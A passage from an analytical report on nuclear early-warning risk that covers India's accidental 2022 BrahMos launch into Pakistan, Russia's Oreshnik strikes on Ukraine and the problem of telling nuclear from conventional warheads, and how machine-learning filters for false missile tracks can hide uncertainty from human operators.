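Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its officials explained that peacetime measures differ from wartime ones. But according to Indian press reports cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan's air force grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March, three days after India admitted the launch. An Indian officer who had not heard about the missile could have mistaken these measures for preparations to attack.

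The physicists Mian and Ramana (2022), who study nuclear risks in South Asia, credit luck for the peaceful outcome. The missile had no warhead, the two countries were at peace, and the BrahMos is apparently not designed to carry nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank, adds that a ceasefire renewed in February 2021 was holding, and that Pakistan was preoccupied with its border with Afghanistan and India with its border with China.

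The short flight also helped. Nobody in Islamabad could have held a proper discussion in the five minutes after the missile turned. By the time leaders could talk, it had crashed without exploding, no second one had followed, and the military could see that there was nothing sensitive at Mian Channu. From then on, Pakistan risked very little by waiting, and each hour without another missile made an attack less likely.

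Pakistan's officials also deserve some credit for how they used that time. The military spokesman protested at a "flagrant violation" of Pakistani airspace, but he declined to guess at a motive and said it was up to India to explain. That left India room to admit a mistake. Such restraint would have been harder if the missile had hit an airliner, and it was a matter of luck that it didn't.

### Two days of silence

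India's launch crew must have known almost at once that a missile had launched, but they may have had no way to stop it. Indian nuclear missiles reportedly carry a self-destruct mechanism, but the BrahMos does not appear to, according to the Federation of American Scientists. O'Donnell assumed that the BrahMos had one and that the crew had ample time to use it, but he was describing the arrangements for a test. Pakistan asked India directly about a self-destruct mechanism and got no public answer.

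If the crew could not destroy the missile, the only remaining safeguard was to telephone Pakistan. Several hotlines connect the two governments and their armed forces. The best known links the Directors General of Military Operations, the officers who oversee each army's operations. In February 2021 both sides had promised to use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding", which would include the accidental launch on 9 March. Pakistani officials said that India did not call. The Stimson Center faults both countries, since Pakistan could also have called to ask about the missile.

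A call from India might not have got through during the flight, but it could have reached Pakistan while Pakistani aircraft were going on alert. Instead, India said nothing until 11 March, a day after Pakistan had made the incident public. Its statement, 75 words long by The Wire's count, blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, 2022). The delay also made the admission less convincing, because confirming what a rival has already announced is much weaker evidence of good faith than volunteering an embarrassing fact.

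No agreement obliged India to report the launch sooner. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, contrasts the 48-hour delay with a 2005 agreement that requires each country to give the other at least 72 hours' notice of a ballistic missile test. The agreement also bars tests with flight paths or impact points near the border or the Line of Control, the ceasefire line in Kashmir. But it does not cover cruise missiles, and a country cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch. In 2007 the two countries agreed to tell each other promptly about accidents involving nuclear weapons, but India classes the BrahMos as conventional.

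### What the Indian inquiry found

India initially blamed a technical malfunction, but within days officials were telling reporters that the cause was human error. *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* (Kadidal, 2022) reports that the Indian Air Force announced on 23 August 2022 that three officers had deviated from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had a financial reason to prefer this explanation. Six weeks before the accident, it had signed a $375 million contract to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines, and buyers worry less about a careless crew than about a faulty missile. This is a reason to treat India's explanation with caution, though the later court evidence does point to the crew.

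Most of that evidence is public only because one of the three officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, sued to get his job back. In March 2023 a government lawyer opposing him told the Delhi High Court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire. A court martial would have tested the evidence against all three, but the government said in an affidavit that May that holding one would have been "inexpedient" because the case was sensitive, according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

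The Air Force gave its fullest explanation in March 2024. According to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024), its inquiry heard 16 witnesses and traced the launch to the missile's combat connectors, which link it to a junction box through which the launch vehicle sends commands. A convoy was due to take the missiles by road as part of an inspection, but its commander had not made sure the crew disconnected them first. The launcher's commander then committed what the Air Force called "an unsafe act of launching", and the rest of the combat crew, who knew the missiles were connected, failed to stop him.

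Sharma disputed his share of the blame but not the basic story. In his reply, reported in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), he said the procedures did not make clear who should disconnect the missiles after a health check. He also said the crew had been briefed on a mission with one missile, but a version with three was then demonstrated to a visiting air commodore, and nobody had told Sharma of the change. In his original petition he accused the air commodore and the squadron leader of overriding safety pop-ups and ignoring a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The Air Force replied that the air commodore was not responsible for the unit's operations, and that Sharma had been inside the vehicle and watched it happen.

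Most likely, the crew were demonstrating a launch and expected the sequence to stop before a real one, but the command reached a missile that was still connected. Neither side has said exactly this in the published accounts. This explanation also leaves unclear why the crew went ahead, since the Air Force says they knew about the connectors. Perhaps they did not think through what the connection meant. Mian and Ramana cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and whose failures are hard to stop once they start. In this case, a connector left attached was harmless until somebody demonstrated a launch, and nobody could recall the missile after it fired.

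The missile's route may have come from war plans. Indian defence sources said it had followed the path it would take in a conflict, but "certain factors" had kept its stored target out of danger. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the crew had loaded the wartime turning points but no final target. If so, the accidental launch produced much the same track as the opening of a real attack, except for its endpoint.

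### The argument that India meant it

Pakistan's government has never accepted the inquiry's result. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022) that individual human error could not excuse systemic lapses. Sharma's remarks about unclear procedures partly support this complaint. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India had still not accepted a year after the launch. Pakistan has officially treated the launch as reckless, but some Pakistani analysts think India fired on purpose.

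Atia Ali Kazmi, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, argues that the missile's layers of locks, codes and authorisations make an accident implausible. She writes that crews normally move missiles in an inert state, but this one was live. She also argues that a precise cruise missile flies to a programmed target, so Mian Channu must have been one. In her view, India was probably testing Pakistan's reaction and then scapegoated three officers. Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, agreed in an essay for the same center after the fighting of May 2025. He cites General Khalid Kidwai, the division's former head, who called the launch a deliberate attempt to gauge responses.

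The disagreement is partly about terminology. Atia Ali Kazmi reserves "accident" for events that happen despite proper care and calls those caused by carelessness "inadvertent". A crew that ignored a red warning was certainly careless, but that does not make the launch deliberate.

A more serious flaw in the argument from safeguards is that it shows only that an accident was unlikely on any given day. A decision in Delhi to fire an unarmed missile through busy airspace at a nuclear-armed neighbour was also unlikely, so we have to compare the two probabilities. The safeguards are weaker evidence against an accident if Sharma is right that people in the vehicle clicked past them.

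The other facts mostly fit both an accident and a deliberate test. A government testing its rival's reaction would send one unarmed missile to an unimportant place, but a crew could do the same by mistake. Delhi might have stayed silent to watch Pakistan's response or out of embarrassment. It might have dismissed the officers because they were guilty or because it needed someone to blame.

Sharma's behaviour in court is better evidence. He has lost his career, so he has a strong reason to say that he was following orders, if he was. In the published accounts he instead blames a senior officer for ignoring warnings and calls the launch an "unfaithful accident". He might be keeping quiet about secret orders. If an officer in his position would do so half the time, his failure to mention any orders doubles the odds of an accident but does not settle the matter. The timing also counts against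 a deliberate test, since India would have been risking the reputation of its best-known export missile just after its largest arms sale.

An accident is therefore much more likely than a deliberate launch. But some of Pakistan's best-informed officials still believe the launch was deliberate, even though Pakistan had the wreckage, a recorded track and India's admission that the launch was accidental. The evidence that could change their minds is in Indian files, and India has not shared the inquiry's findings with them.

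### The same track in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India reportedly used BrahMos missiles against Pakistani military targets. Suppose the missile of March 2022 had flown the same path on one of those nights.

Almost every clue that had suggested an accident would have been gone. Indian forces were moving, their radio traffic was heavy, and other missiles were in the air, so Pakistan could not have been reassured by the absence of an accompanying attack. It would also have been working under its wartime rules. Pakistani officers would have had trouble believing an Indian officer who telephoned to say that this particular missile was a mistake, even if he was telling the truth.

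Pakistan would not necessarily have responded with nuclear weapons. Zahir Kazmi writes that because Pakistan cannot tell what a BrahMos is carrying, it might rationally have to launch an immediate nuclear response. Yet by his own account, India fired such missiles deep into Pakistan that month, and Pakistan did not respond that way. Pakistan would probably have assumed that one more missile landing in a field near Mian Channu had missed its target. The danger would have been much greater if the missile had hit something connected with Pakistan's nuclear forces.

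In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff at the time of the strike, said that an Indian loitering munition had hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. The hills are near the Sargodha air base, and The Free Press Journal's *Indian Drone Accidentally Hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills During Operation Sindoor* describes them as an important nuclear-related site. The drone had been looking for radars, ran low on fuel without finding one and came down on a hillside, as The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) also reported.

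Chauhan has an interest in calling the strike a mistake, and nobody outside India can check his claim. If he is right, an accidental strike on a nuclear-linked site during a war did not lead to nuclear use, which is mildly encouraging. But a small, slow drone is much less frightening than a BrahMos, and he did not explain the strike publicly until 15 months later.

### No agreement on accidents

Soon after the 2022 launch, O'Donnell proposed that India and Pakistan exchange letters extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles, and that they promise to report any accidental launch immediately. The promise to report would have been more useful on 9 March.

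Neither had happened by March 2024, when the Stimson Center examined why. The accident had cost India about $2.9 million and caused some embarrassment, but not enough to force a change of policy. Agreeing to new rules would also have meant conceding Pakistan's criticisms at a time when Delhi wanted as little to do with Islamabad as possible. And India maintains that its cruise missiles are conventional, so it does not want to include them in an agreement written for nuclear-capable missiles. Zahir Kazmi, writing after the 2025 fighting, said that the notification agreement still covered only ballistic missiles and that India had rejected a Pakistani offer to widen it.

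India's concern about the status of its cruise missiles gives it a reason to resist the first remedy, but little reason to resist the second, a promise to telephone whenever a missile of any kind is launched by mistake. India could make that promise without saying what its missiles can carry. The two governments are not known to have made such a promise.

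## Russia's Oreshnik strike of 2024 and missiles that can carry either warhead

Before dawn on 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia was at war with Ukraine and had told the United States about the launch in advance, so there was no question of an accident, as there had been for Pakistani officers with India's missile in 2022. But it was unclear what the missile carried. President Vladimir Putin called it Oreshnik ("hazel tree"), and it is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

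### What hit Dnipro

The target was Pivdenmash, a factory that built heavy nuclear missiles in Soviet times. *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (Rehbein and Swegle, 2025), by two physicists who used to work in American nuclear weapons laboratories, describes six warheads that each released six smaller projectiles. The projectiles apparently contained no explosive and relied on their speed, about Mach 11, to do damage. The strike released far less energy than a nuclear weapon, though Putin compared their effects. On Rehbein and Swegle's figures for energy per kilogram, an 800 kg warhead at that speed hits with the energy of about 1.3 tons of TNT (they give 1.8, apparently a slip), compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

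Lopez reports in *Russians Launch New Missile at Dnipro* that Sabrina Singh, the Pentagon's deputy press secretary, called the Oreshnik an experimental intermediate-range missile and said Russia had based it on the RS-26 Rubezh, an intercontinental design. The usual boundary between the two classes is 5,500 km. Rehbein and Swegle note that the Rubezh flew 5,700 km in one test, just over that boundary, and about 2,000 km in four later ones. They expect the Oreshnik to reach much of Europe in roughly 20 minutes or less. Dnipro is only about 800 km from the launch site, the Kapustin Yar test range in southern Russia.

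### What warning staff could know before impact

American infrared satellites almost certainly detected the launch. The United States has published little about this, but the missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis has said that American intelligence identified the Oreshnik as an RS-26 partly from data on how long its engines burned, which such satellites can time. Radars probably followed the rest of the flight. Rehbein and Swegle, citing the defence publisher Janes, say that NATO's missile-defence radars in Poland and Romania and American destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean should have observed it, though this does not confirm that they did.

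According to Ukraine, the missile was in the air for 15 minutes. On the most efficient path it would have covered the 800 km in seven or eight minutes, so Russia must have fired it on a steeper one. The longer flight gave warning staff more time, and once the engines stopped, a good track would have shown that the missile was going to land in Ukraine and not in a NATO country.

The missile's class was harder to identify. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy at first thought it had the characteristics of an intercontinental missile, but the American government later identified it as intermediate-range (Michigan Public, 2024). Singh said the two types have similar flight paths and differ mainly in range and purpose. A steep trajectory also makes range harder to judge, because the missile lands far short of its maximum range.

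Radar tracking could not show what was inside the warheads. A block of metal with the shape and weight of a nuclear warhead flies the same way, so the likelihood ratio between "nuclear" and "conventional" is close to 1, as it is between attack and accident. If anything, the radar data could mislead. Before this strike, only nuclear missiles had carried several warheads for separate targets, so an officer who counted six objects had some reason to think they were nuclear.

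American officials therefore had to rely on what they already believed about Russia's plans. Janes reported that the Pentagon had been briefing Ukraine for days about a possible attack. Singh said the Pentagon had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had not changed its own, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

Lopez writes that Singh described the warhead as conventional, while Janes reports that she declined to say what type it was. By the time she spoke, it hardly mattered, because the missile had landed without a nuclear explosion.

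### Half an hour's notice

Singh said that Russia had notified the United States "briefly, before the launch, through nuclear risk reduction channels". Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said Moscow had sent an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before the launch, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). The two accounts are compatible, since 30 minutes is brief compared with the 24 hours' notice that the 1988 launch agreement requires. That agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles, so Russia probably had no duty to give notice.

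Thirty minutes' notice is too short for diplomacy but long enough to alert a warning centre. Staff who knew that a launch from Kapustin Yar was coming were much less likely to mistake it for the start of an attack on their own country. But the notice could not prove what the missile carried, because a government about to use a nuclear weapon could have sent the same message. Neither Russia nor the United States is known to have published the text, so it is unclear whether Russia said that the warheads were conventional.

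Russia has fired Oreshniks at Ukraine on two later nights, and the evidence of notice is weaker for both.

| Date | Where the warheads came down | Did Russia notify the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Dnipro | Yes, according to both governments |
| 8 January 2026 | Lviv region | Unclear |
| 24 May 2026 | Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv; a second missile in Russian-occupied Donetsk region | Yes, according to a Ukrainian analyst |
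| 11–14 June 2026 | No known strike | Yes, according to Ukrainian media |

Long War Journal's *Russia uses new Oreshnik missile for second time in Ukraine* (2026) leaves open whether Russia gave notice of the January strike. Zelenskyy and the American embassy both warned of an attack hours earlier, but they could have learned of it from intelligence. The claim that Russia gave notice in May comes from Ihor Chalenko, a political analyst quoted in 24 Канал's *Ще з часів холодної війни*. He is probably right that Russia sends these notices to protect itself. He also says that without one, leaders would decide on a strike against Russia within tens of seconds. That is hard to believe, because an American president would have minutes to decide and the missile would be falling on Ukraine.

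According to Радио Свобода's *СМИ*, two Ukrainian outlets cited a source who said Russia had warned Washington of a possible Oreshnik strike between 11 and 14 June. That window is four days, as long as a notice lasts under the 1988 agreement. If the outlets were right, Russia may be using the agreement's format for a missile that the agreement does not cover. The window apparently passed without a strike. Russia had still fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine only three times by 11 September, when a Russian lawmaker threatened a fourth strike, according to Mukhina's *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (2026).

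Notice would have been most useful in January. The missile landed about 60 km from Poland after a flight of roughly 1,600 km, so if it had flown another 4% farther, its warheads would have landed in NATO territory. While the engines were burning, the area where the warheads might land must have included part of Poland. Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ* reported that Britain's ambassador warned of the risk of miscalculation at the UN Security Council.

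Ukraine's military found inert warheads after all three strikes, according to Lrytas' *Ukrainos tyrėjai paviešino, ką rado „Orešnik“ smūgio vietoje* (2026). The warheads at Bila Tserkva were blocks of metal and concrete that left craters about three metres wide. Putin said in June 2026 that Russia had never used the Oreshnik in combat and had hit a "shed" to see how the blocks fell, according to Москва 24's *Путин заявил, что ни одного боевого применения "Орешника" по Украине не было* (2026). Podvig thinks Russia uses the missile for signalling, so destruction is "not necessarily the goal", according to Cyprus Mail's *Putin sends warning to Ukraine and West* (2026).

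Each Oreshnik strike with dummy warheads makes it more reasonable to expect dummies in the next one. But a nuclear-armed Oreshnik could be launched from the same test range, fly the same path and follow the same kind of advance notice. There is no public sign that Russia plans this, though a series of strikes with dummy warheads would be good cover for it.

### Warhead ambiguity before launch and in flight

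*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) gives the fullest account of how a state can misjudge what a weapon carries. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the minutes after a launch from the days or weeks before it. Once a missile is in flight, the defender has only its track. Before launch, intelligence analysts watch missiles and aircraft at their bases or on the move, but they may not know whether a type of missile has a nuclear role. They may also confuse the nuclear version with a conventional one that looks much the same, or know that a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead without knowing which is loaded.

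Both kinds of mistake have happened. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about 80 coastal defence cruise missiles to Cuba, with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but assumed they were conventional, so the military planned an invasion without understanding that its troops might face nuclear weapons. In 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. The mistake helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one.

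Acton thinks ambiguity before launch could be more dangerous than ambiguity in flight. It lasts longer, so a government has time to do something rash, such as attacking missiles it believes to be conventional. Mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one makes an attack on the other side look safer than it is, so this mistake adds to the risk of escalation before launch but not in flight. In 2020, only the United States and Russia could launch nuclear weapons before an incoming warhead exploded, so a wrong guess in flight could not have mattered between India and Pakistan, for example. China is now building that ability, which weakens the last argument.

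When Acton wrote, ambiguity in flight was only theoretical, with the probable exception of the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. It has since occurred with the BrahMos and then the Oreshnik. Neither case led to nuclear retaliation, and both flights ended before a wrong guess could have done much harm.

The Oreshnik now also raises the slower problem. On 30 December 2025, the Russian and Belarusian defence ministries announced that an Oreshnik battalion had begun combat duty in Belarus. Their footage showed support vehicles but no launchers, and the site was apparently unfinished, according to Long War Journal. NATO's analysts have to judge whether the missiles are there and, if so, which warheads are with them. They may learn little from the base itself. Acton found that Russia seems to group few, if any, of its ambiguous missiles by nuclear or conventional role, whereas China appears to keep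 its nuclear and conventional launch brigades apart.

### Why states keep such missiles

Acton thinks nuclear-armed states are highly unlikely to give up ambiguous weapons, for strategic, financial, psychological and organisational reasons. The Oreshnik illustrates some of these. Rehbein and Swegle suspect that Russia adapted missiles it already had, which is presumably cheaper than designing a purely conventional one. They think Russia mainly wanted more ways to escalate without using nuclear weapons, and call the possibility of a nuclear payload a "convenient bonus". That possibility also makes a conventional strike more frightening, because the next missile might be nuclear.

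Governments sought this effect long before the Oreshnik. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Europe and described them in press releases as "atomic-capable". All B-29s could in theory carry an atomic bomb, but these lacked the necessary modifications.

But the sender cannot control how the other side reads such a signal. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers around the Korean Peninsula as a conventional show of force. It had modified the bombers so that they could not carry nuclear weapons, but North Korea called one of the exercises a "nuclear bomb dropping drill".

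Since he does not expect these weapons to disappear, Acton proposes smaller steps, mostly for the United States to take or to offer to Russia and China:

- **New weapons.** The three countries would agree not to acquire ambiguous missiles of intercontinental range, and American officials would have to consider a formal assessment of the escalation risk before buying any new type of ambiguous weapon.
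- **Declarations.** Each country would say, publicly or privately, whether each type of missile and aircraft it deploys is nuclear, conventional or dual-use. They would also discuss any visible differences between the versions.
- **Planning.** American commanders would assume that either side might misidentify the other's weapons, and would weigh that risk before striking with or against ambiguous ones.
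- **Assurances.** The United States would say so when the weapons it was using were conventional, and would explain any nuclear signal it meant to send.

The first two measures would have done little about the strike on Dnipro, because the Oreshnik is probably not intercontinental and declaring it dual-use would only have confirmed the problem. In Belarus, visible differences between nuclear and conventional units could help analysts tell them apart, provided Russia keeps to those differences in wartime. An assurance fits the Dnipro case best, and Russia's notice was at least a step towards one. But an assurance helps only if the receiving government believes it, which is hardest in a crisis.

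### Treating every missile as nuclear

In August 2020 two officers of the Russian General Staff, Major General Andrei Sterlin and Colonel Alexander Khryapin, wrote in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the armed forces' newspaper, that Russia would regard any ballistic missile attacking it as nuclear, because nobody can tell which warhead a missile is carrying while it is in flight. They said word of the launch would go automatically to Russia's leaders, who would decide the scale of the nuclear response according to the situation.

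The two officers are right that sensors cannot identify the warhead. But their rule replaces an unknown probability with certainty, which can change the decision without any new evidence. On the calm day in the earlier worked example, no number of sensors could raise the probability of a deliberate attack above 50%. Suppose one such attack in five would be nuclear. The probability of a nuclear attack is then 10%. Assuming every attacking missile is nuclear raises it to 50%, and assuming every incoming missile is an attack raises it to 100%. If the threshold for launching is 90%, Russia's leaders should hold back in the first two cases and launch in the third, even though the radar track is the same in all three.

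The case for the rule is that it could deter an attack. Russia has long worried that the United States could destroy important targets with accurate conventional missiles, and an American president who believes the rule has a strong reason not to try. It is uncertain whether Russia would follow the rule. Ukraine fired ATACMS, American-made ballistic missiles, into Russia in the days before the Dnipro strike, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This was an easy test, however, because ATACMS has no nuclear version and Ukraine has no nuclear warheads. The officers also left the scale of the response to the leadership, which could therefore do less than the rule suggests.

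An adversary that believes the rule may not behave as Russia hopes, because a government that expects nuclear retaliation for a conventional missile has less reason to keep its first strike conventional. The rule also makes accidental launches more dangerous without deterring them. The Indian crew of 2022 did not decide to attack Pakistan, so no threat of retaliation could have stopped them.

There are also few situations, if any, in which Russia's leaders would need the rule. If one or two missiles are approaching, the leaders can usually wait for the impact, which will show whether the warheads were nuclear, and still have the forces to respond. If hundreds are heading for Russian silos, the size of the attack already suggests an attempt to disarm the country, whatever the warheads contain. The difficult case is a small salvo aimed at Moscow or at the warning radars, because Russia might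 lose its leaders or its ability to detect a second wave if it waits. Even then, assuming that the warheads are nuclear does not make a nuclear response wise, and Russia's older practice of waiting for explosions on its own soil would be safer.

Russia's own strikes depended on other countries not adopting the same rule of treating every ballistic missile as nuclear. Under that rule, NATO officers in January 2026 would have had to report a possible nuclear attack on Poland until tracking showed that the Oreshnik would fall short of the border.

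## Machine learning in missile warning

Warning staff must establish that a track is a missile before anyone can ask what it carries, and most of the tracks that American staff follow are not missiles. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false events for every real one. The Space Force hopes that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, can filter out many of these false events.

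The two figures imply only about five real missiles a month, yet staff at Buckley alone count six to 20 on a quiet shift. The figures probably describe different stages of processing. Either way, false tracks far outnumber missiles. A false track is much less serious than a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979, because staff dismiss nearly all false tracks without telling anyone senior.

### What is in use and what is only planned

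The best-documented tool is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, developed by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. It uses data from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of American warning satellites. The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false in real time. According to Sodders, a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that it could cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real events. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gives 2025 as the start of operational use. The Space Force does not appear to have said publicly whether that happened.

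Public descriptions differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that operators never see rejected tracks and so cannot overrule the software. But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to the operator, who would decide.

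Buckley's warning squadron accepted part of a new data-processing system called FORGE in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command, the Space Force branch that runs such units. This does not establish that the false-track software is also running there.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is accepting proposals until 24 September 2026 for a more ambitious project, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture, and show it within five seconds of receiving the data, or preferably two. It would assign events to "specific threat actors", attach confidence scores to its alerts, and send the alerts to people or into automated workflows.

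The call for proposals does not mention nuclear warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project mainly as help for overworked missile-defence crews, who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. A mistake in missile defence may waste an interceptor, which is much less serious than a mistaken report of a nuclear attack. But the same data could also be used for nuclear warning, and NORAD has worked with the Defense Innovation Unit before. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, cite reports of a joint project, Pathfinder, to fuse military, commercial and government sensor data for early warning.

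Russia's system sends an automatic warning to the leadership when it records a launch, according to Hruby and Miller. The officer on duty reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake and should go no further. The automated steps could run on hand-written rules, without machine learning, and the details of Russia's data processing are secret. Russia has announced that it will use AI for decision-making at its National Defense Control Center in Moscow, but that centre handles far more than nuclear warning.

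Reports about a Chinese early-warning platform contradict each other. The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025) says that engineers in Nanjing have built a platform to combine early-warning data from radars, satellites and other sensors, and that the Chinese military has deployed a prototype. Asia Times describes the same platform as a plan outlined in an academic paper. The engineers wrote that it could schedule up to 1,000 data-processing tasks, but Army Recognition's *China tests its own Golden Dome variant* reports this as the ability to monitor 1,000 missile launches. The platform may or may not use machine learning.

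| Project | Last known status | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| US false-track software | Due in service by March 2025 | Whether it is in service; whether operators see rejected tracks |
| US Pathfinder | Reported as a project by 2021 | Its present role in nuclear warning |
| US Synthesis Engine | Bids due 24 September 2026 | The winner; any link to nuclear warning |
| Russian automatic warnings | In use | Whether any machine learning is involved |
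| Chinese data platform | Prototype, perhaps deployed | How it weighs conflicting sensors |

### The case for the software

Assessing 6,500 tracks a month at two minutes each would take staff about seven hours a day. If the software filtered out 80% of them, that would fall to less than an hour and a half. Staff presumably spend only seconds on most tracks now, which is part of the problem, because an officer who has dismissed 1,200 in a row is used to dismissing them. With the filter, about one track in 240 would be real, which is still a low rate, but an officer would have five times as long to assess each track.

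The clutter is also likely to grow. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so better satellites make the sorting harder. Software has an advantage in this work because it does not get tired during a night shift, as people do.

Software could also detect faulty sensors. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a network of hundreds of warning satellites. According to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, an internal report from January 2026 cited a high probability that staff would discover serious defects only once the satellites were in orbit. A program trained on each satellite's normal output could flag a satellite that starts to behave oddly. A similar program might have recognised the random twos that NORAD's faulty chip produced in 1980, though the program NORAD installed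 to catch that fault missed it when it returned.

Comparing sources may be the most valuable use. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI could check a suspected launch against the infrared signatures of earlier launches from the same place. Several of the historical alarms came down to somebody failing to connect two facts that were already available:

- In 1979 the Mount Hebo radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. Software could have compared its path with the predicted paths of known objects in orbit.
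- In 1983 the sun, a Soviet satellite and an American missile base were in line. A computer could have calculated that in advance and lowered its confidence for those minutes.
- In 1995 Norway's notice had reached Moscow but not the radar crews. Software that read every launch notice could have put it on their screens next to the track.

None of this requires especially advanced AI. The second and third examples need little more than good record-keeping, but a machine can do it consistently for every track.

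Faster sorting might also give leaders more time. On Blair's timetable, a president has about seven minutes to decide after hearing the options. If software let staff grade their confidence by minute two instead of minute four, and every later step moved up by the same amount, the president would have about nine minutes. Hruby and Miller describe another way to gain time. If a satellite detected a launch from a site where analysts had already seen preparations, staff could alert the leadership before a second sensor confirmed it.

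But an officer could have used the two minutes saved at the start to question the report. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in 2020 that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each step, because machines are faster. Another option is to keep the deadline at minute four and let the officer spend all of that time examining the one track that matters. Hruby and Miller themselves note that faster warning is not necessarily the best way to give leaders more time.

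### Is it a missile, and was it meant?

The false-track trial is a fairly good example of what this kind of software can do. The filter kept every real missile and one in five false tracks, so passing it multiplies the odds that a track is real by five. Passing the filter does not help distinguish an attack from an accident, because a missile fired by mistake gives off the same heat and is just as likely to pass.

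Hruby and Miller go further and expect that a well-trained system could tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one better than people can. They call this perhaps the most stabilising use of AI with advanced sensors. Such a system would be stabilising, but software can only use differences that the sensors detect. It may well learn to tell a heavy warhead from a light decoy. It could not have told the Oreshnik's dummy warheads from nuclear ones of the same shape and weight, except by guessing from what Russia had done before.

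Some companies sell software that assesses intentions from background information instead of sensor readings. Rhombus Power, an American firm, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got about 25,000 right, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. This 78% success rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, since a daily prediction that a given country will not fire a missile will usually be right.

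Rhombus officials also claim that the firm helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it might have seemed. If the company's own account is true, this was a real benefit, and it came from correcting a prior belief before any launch. A system like this can better inform an estimate of intent, but the result is still an estimate and should not look like a sensor reading on the screen.

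### How doubt disappears before anyone sees it

A faint heat source detected by a satellite goes through several stages of processing before a senior officer reads about it. Each stage can lose information about how uncertain the detection is, even if every program works as designed.

A filter that removes weak tracks can hide signs of an attack. Suppose ten faint tracks appear over one stretch of ocean, and the software gives each a 30% chance of being a missile. A filter that hides everything below 50% would leave the screen empty. If the ten tracks have separate causes, the chance that at least one is a missile is 97%. If they all come from sunlight on the same bank of cloud, as the five false detections in the 1983 Petrov incident probably did, it may be only 30%. An officer who could see the tracks might work out which case was more likely, but with an empty screen would not know there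 was anything to work out.

This also weakens the check that worked in November 1979, when empty sensor screens showed that the attack on NORAD's display was false. An empty screen is good evidence that there is no attack only if the officer knows that a filter has not removed detections from it.

The software then applies a cut-off to the remaining tracks, turning each score into a label. Suppose it labels any track scoring above 0.50 a missile, and its scores are accurate, so that 51% of tracks scoring 0.51 are missiles. Track A, which scores 0.51, and track B, which scores 0.99, produce the same alert.

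| | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| What the officer sees | MISSILE | MISSILE |
| False alerts in 100 such cases | 49 | 1 |
| Chance of a missile after an independent second sensor agrees | 95% | 99.95% |
| Chance of an attack, if half of such missiles are attacks | 26% | 50% |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that the second sensor is 20 times more likely to report a missile when one is there than when none is. Even then, one in 20 alerts like A's would be false, compared with one in 2,000 like B's. The last row is based only on the scores.

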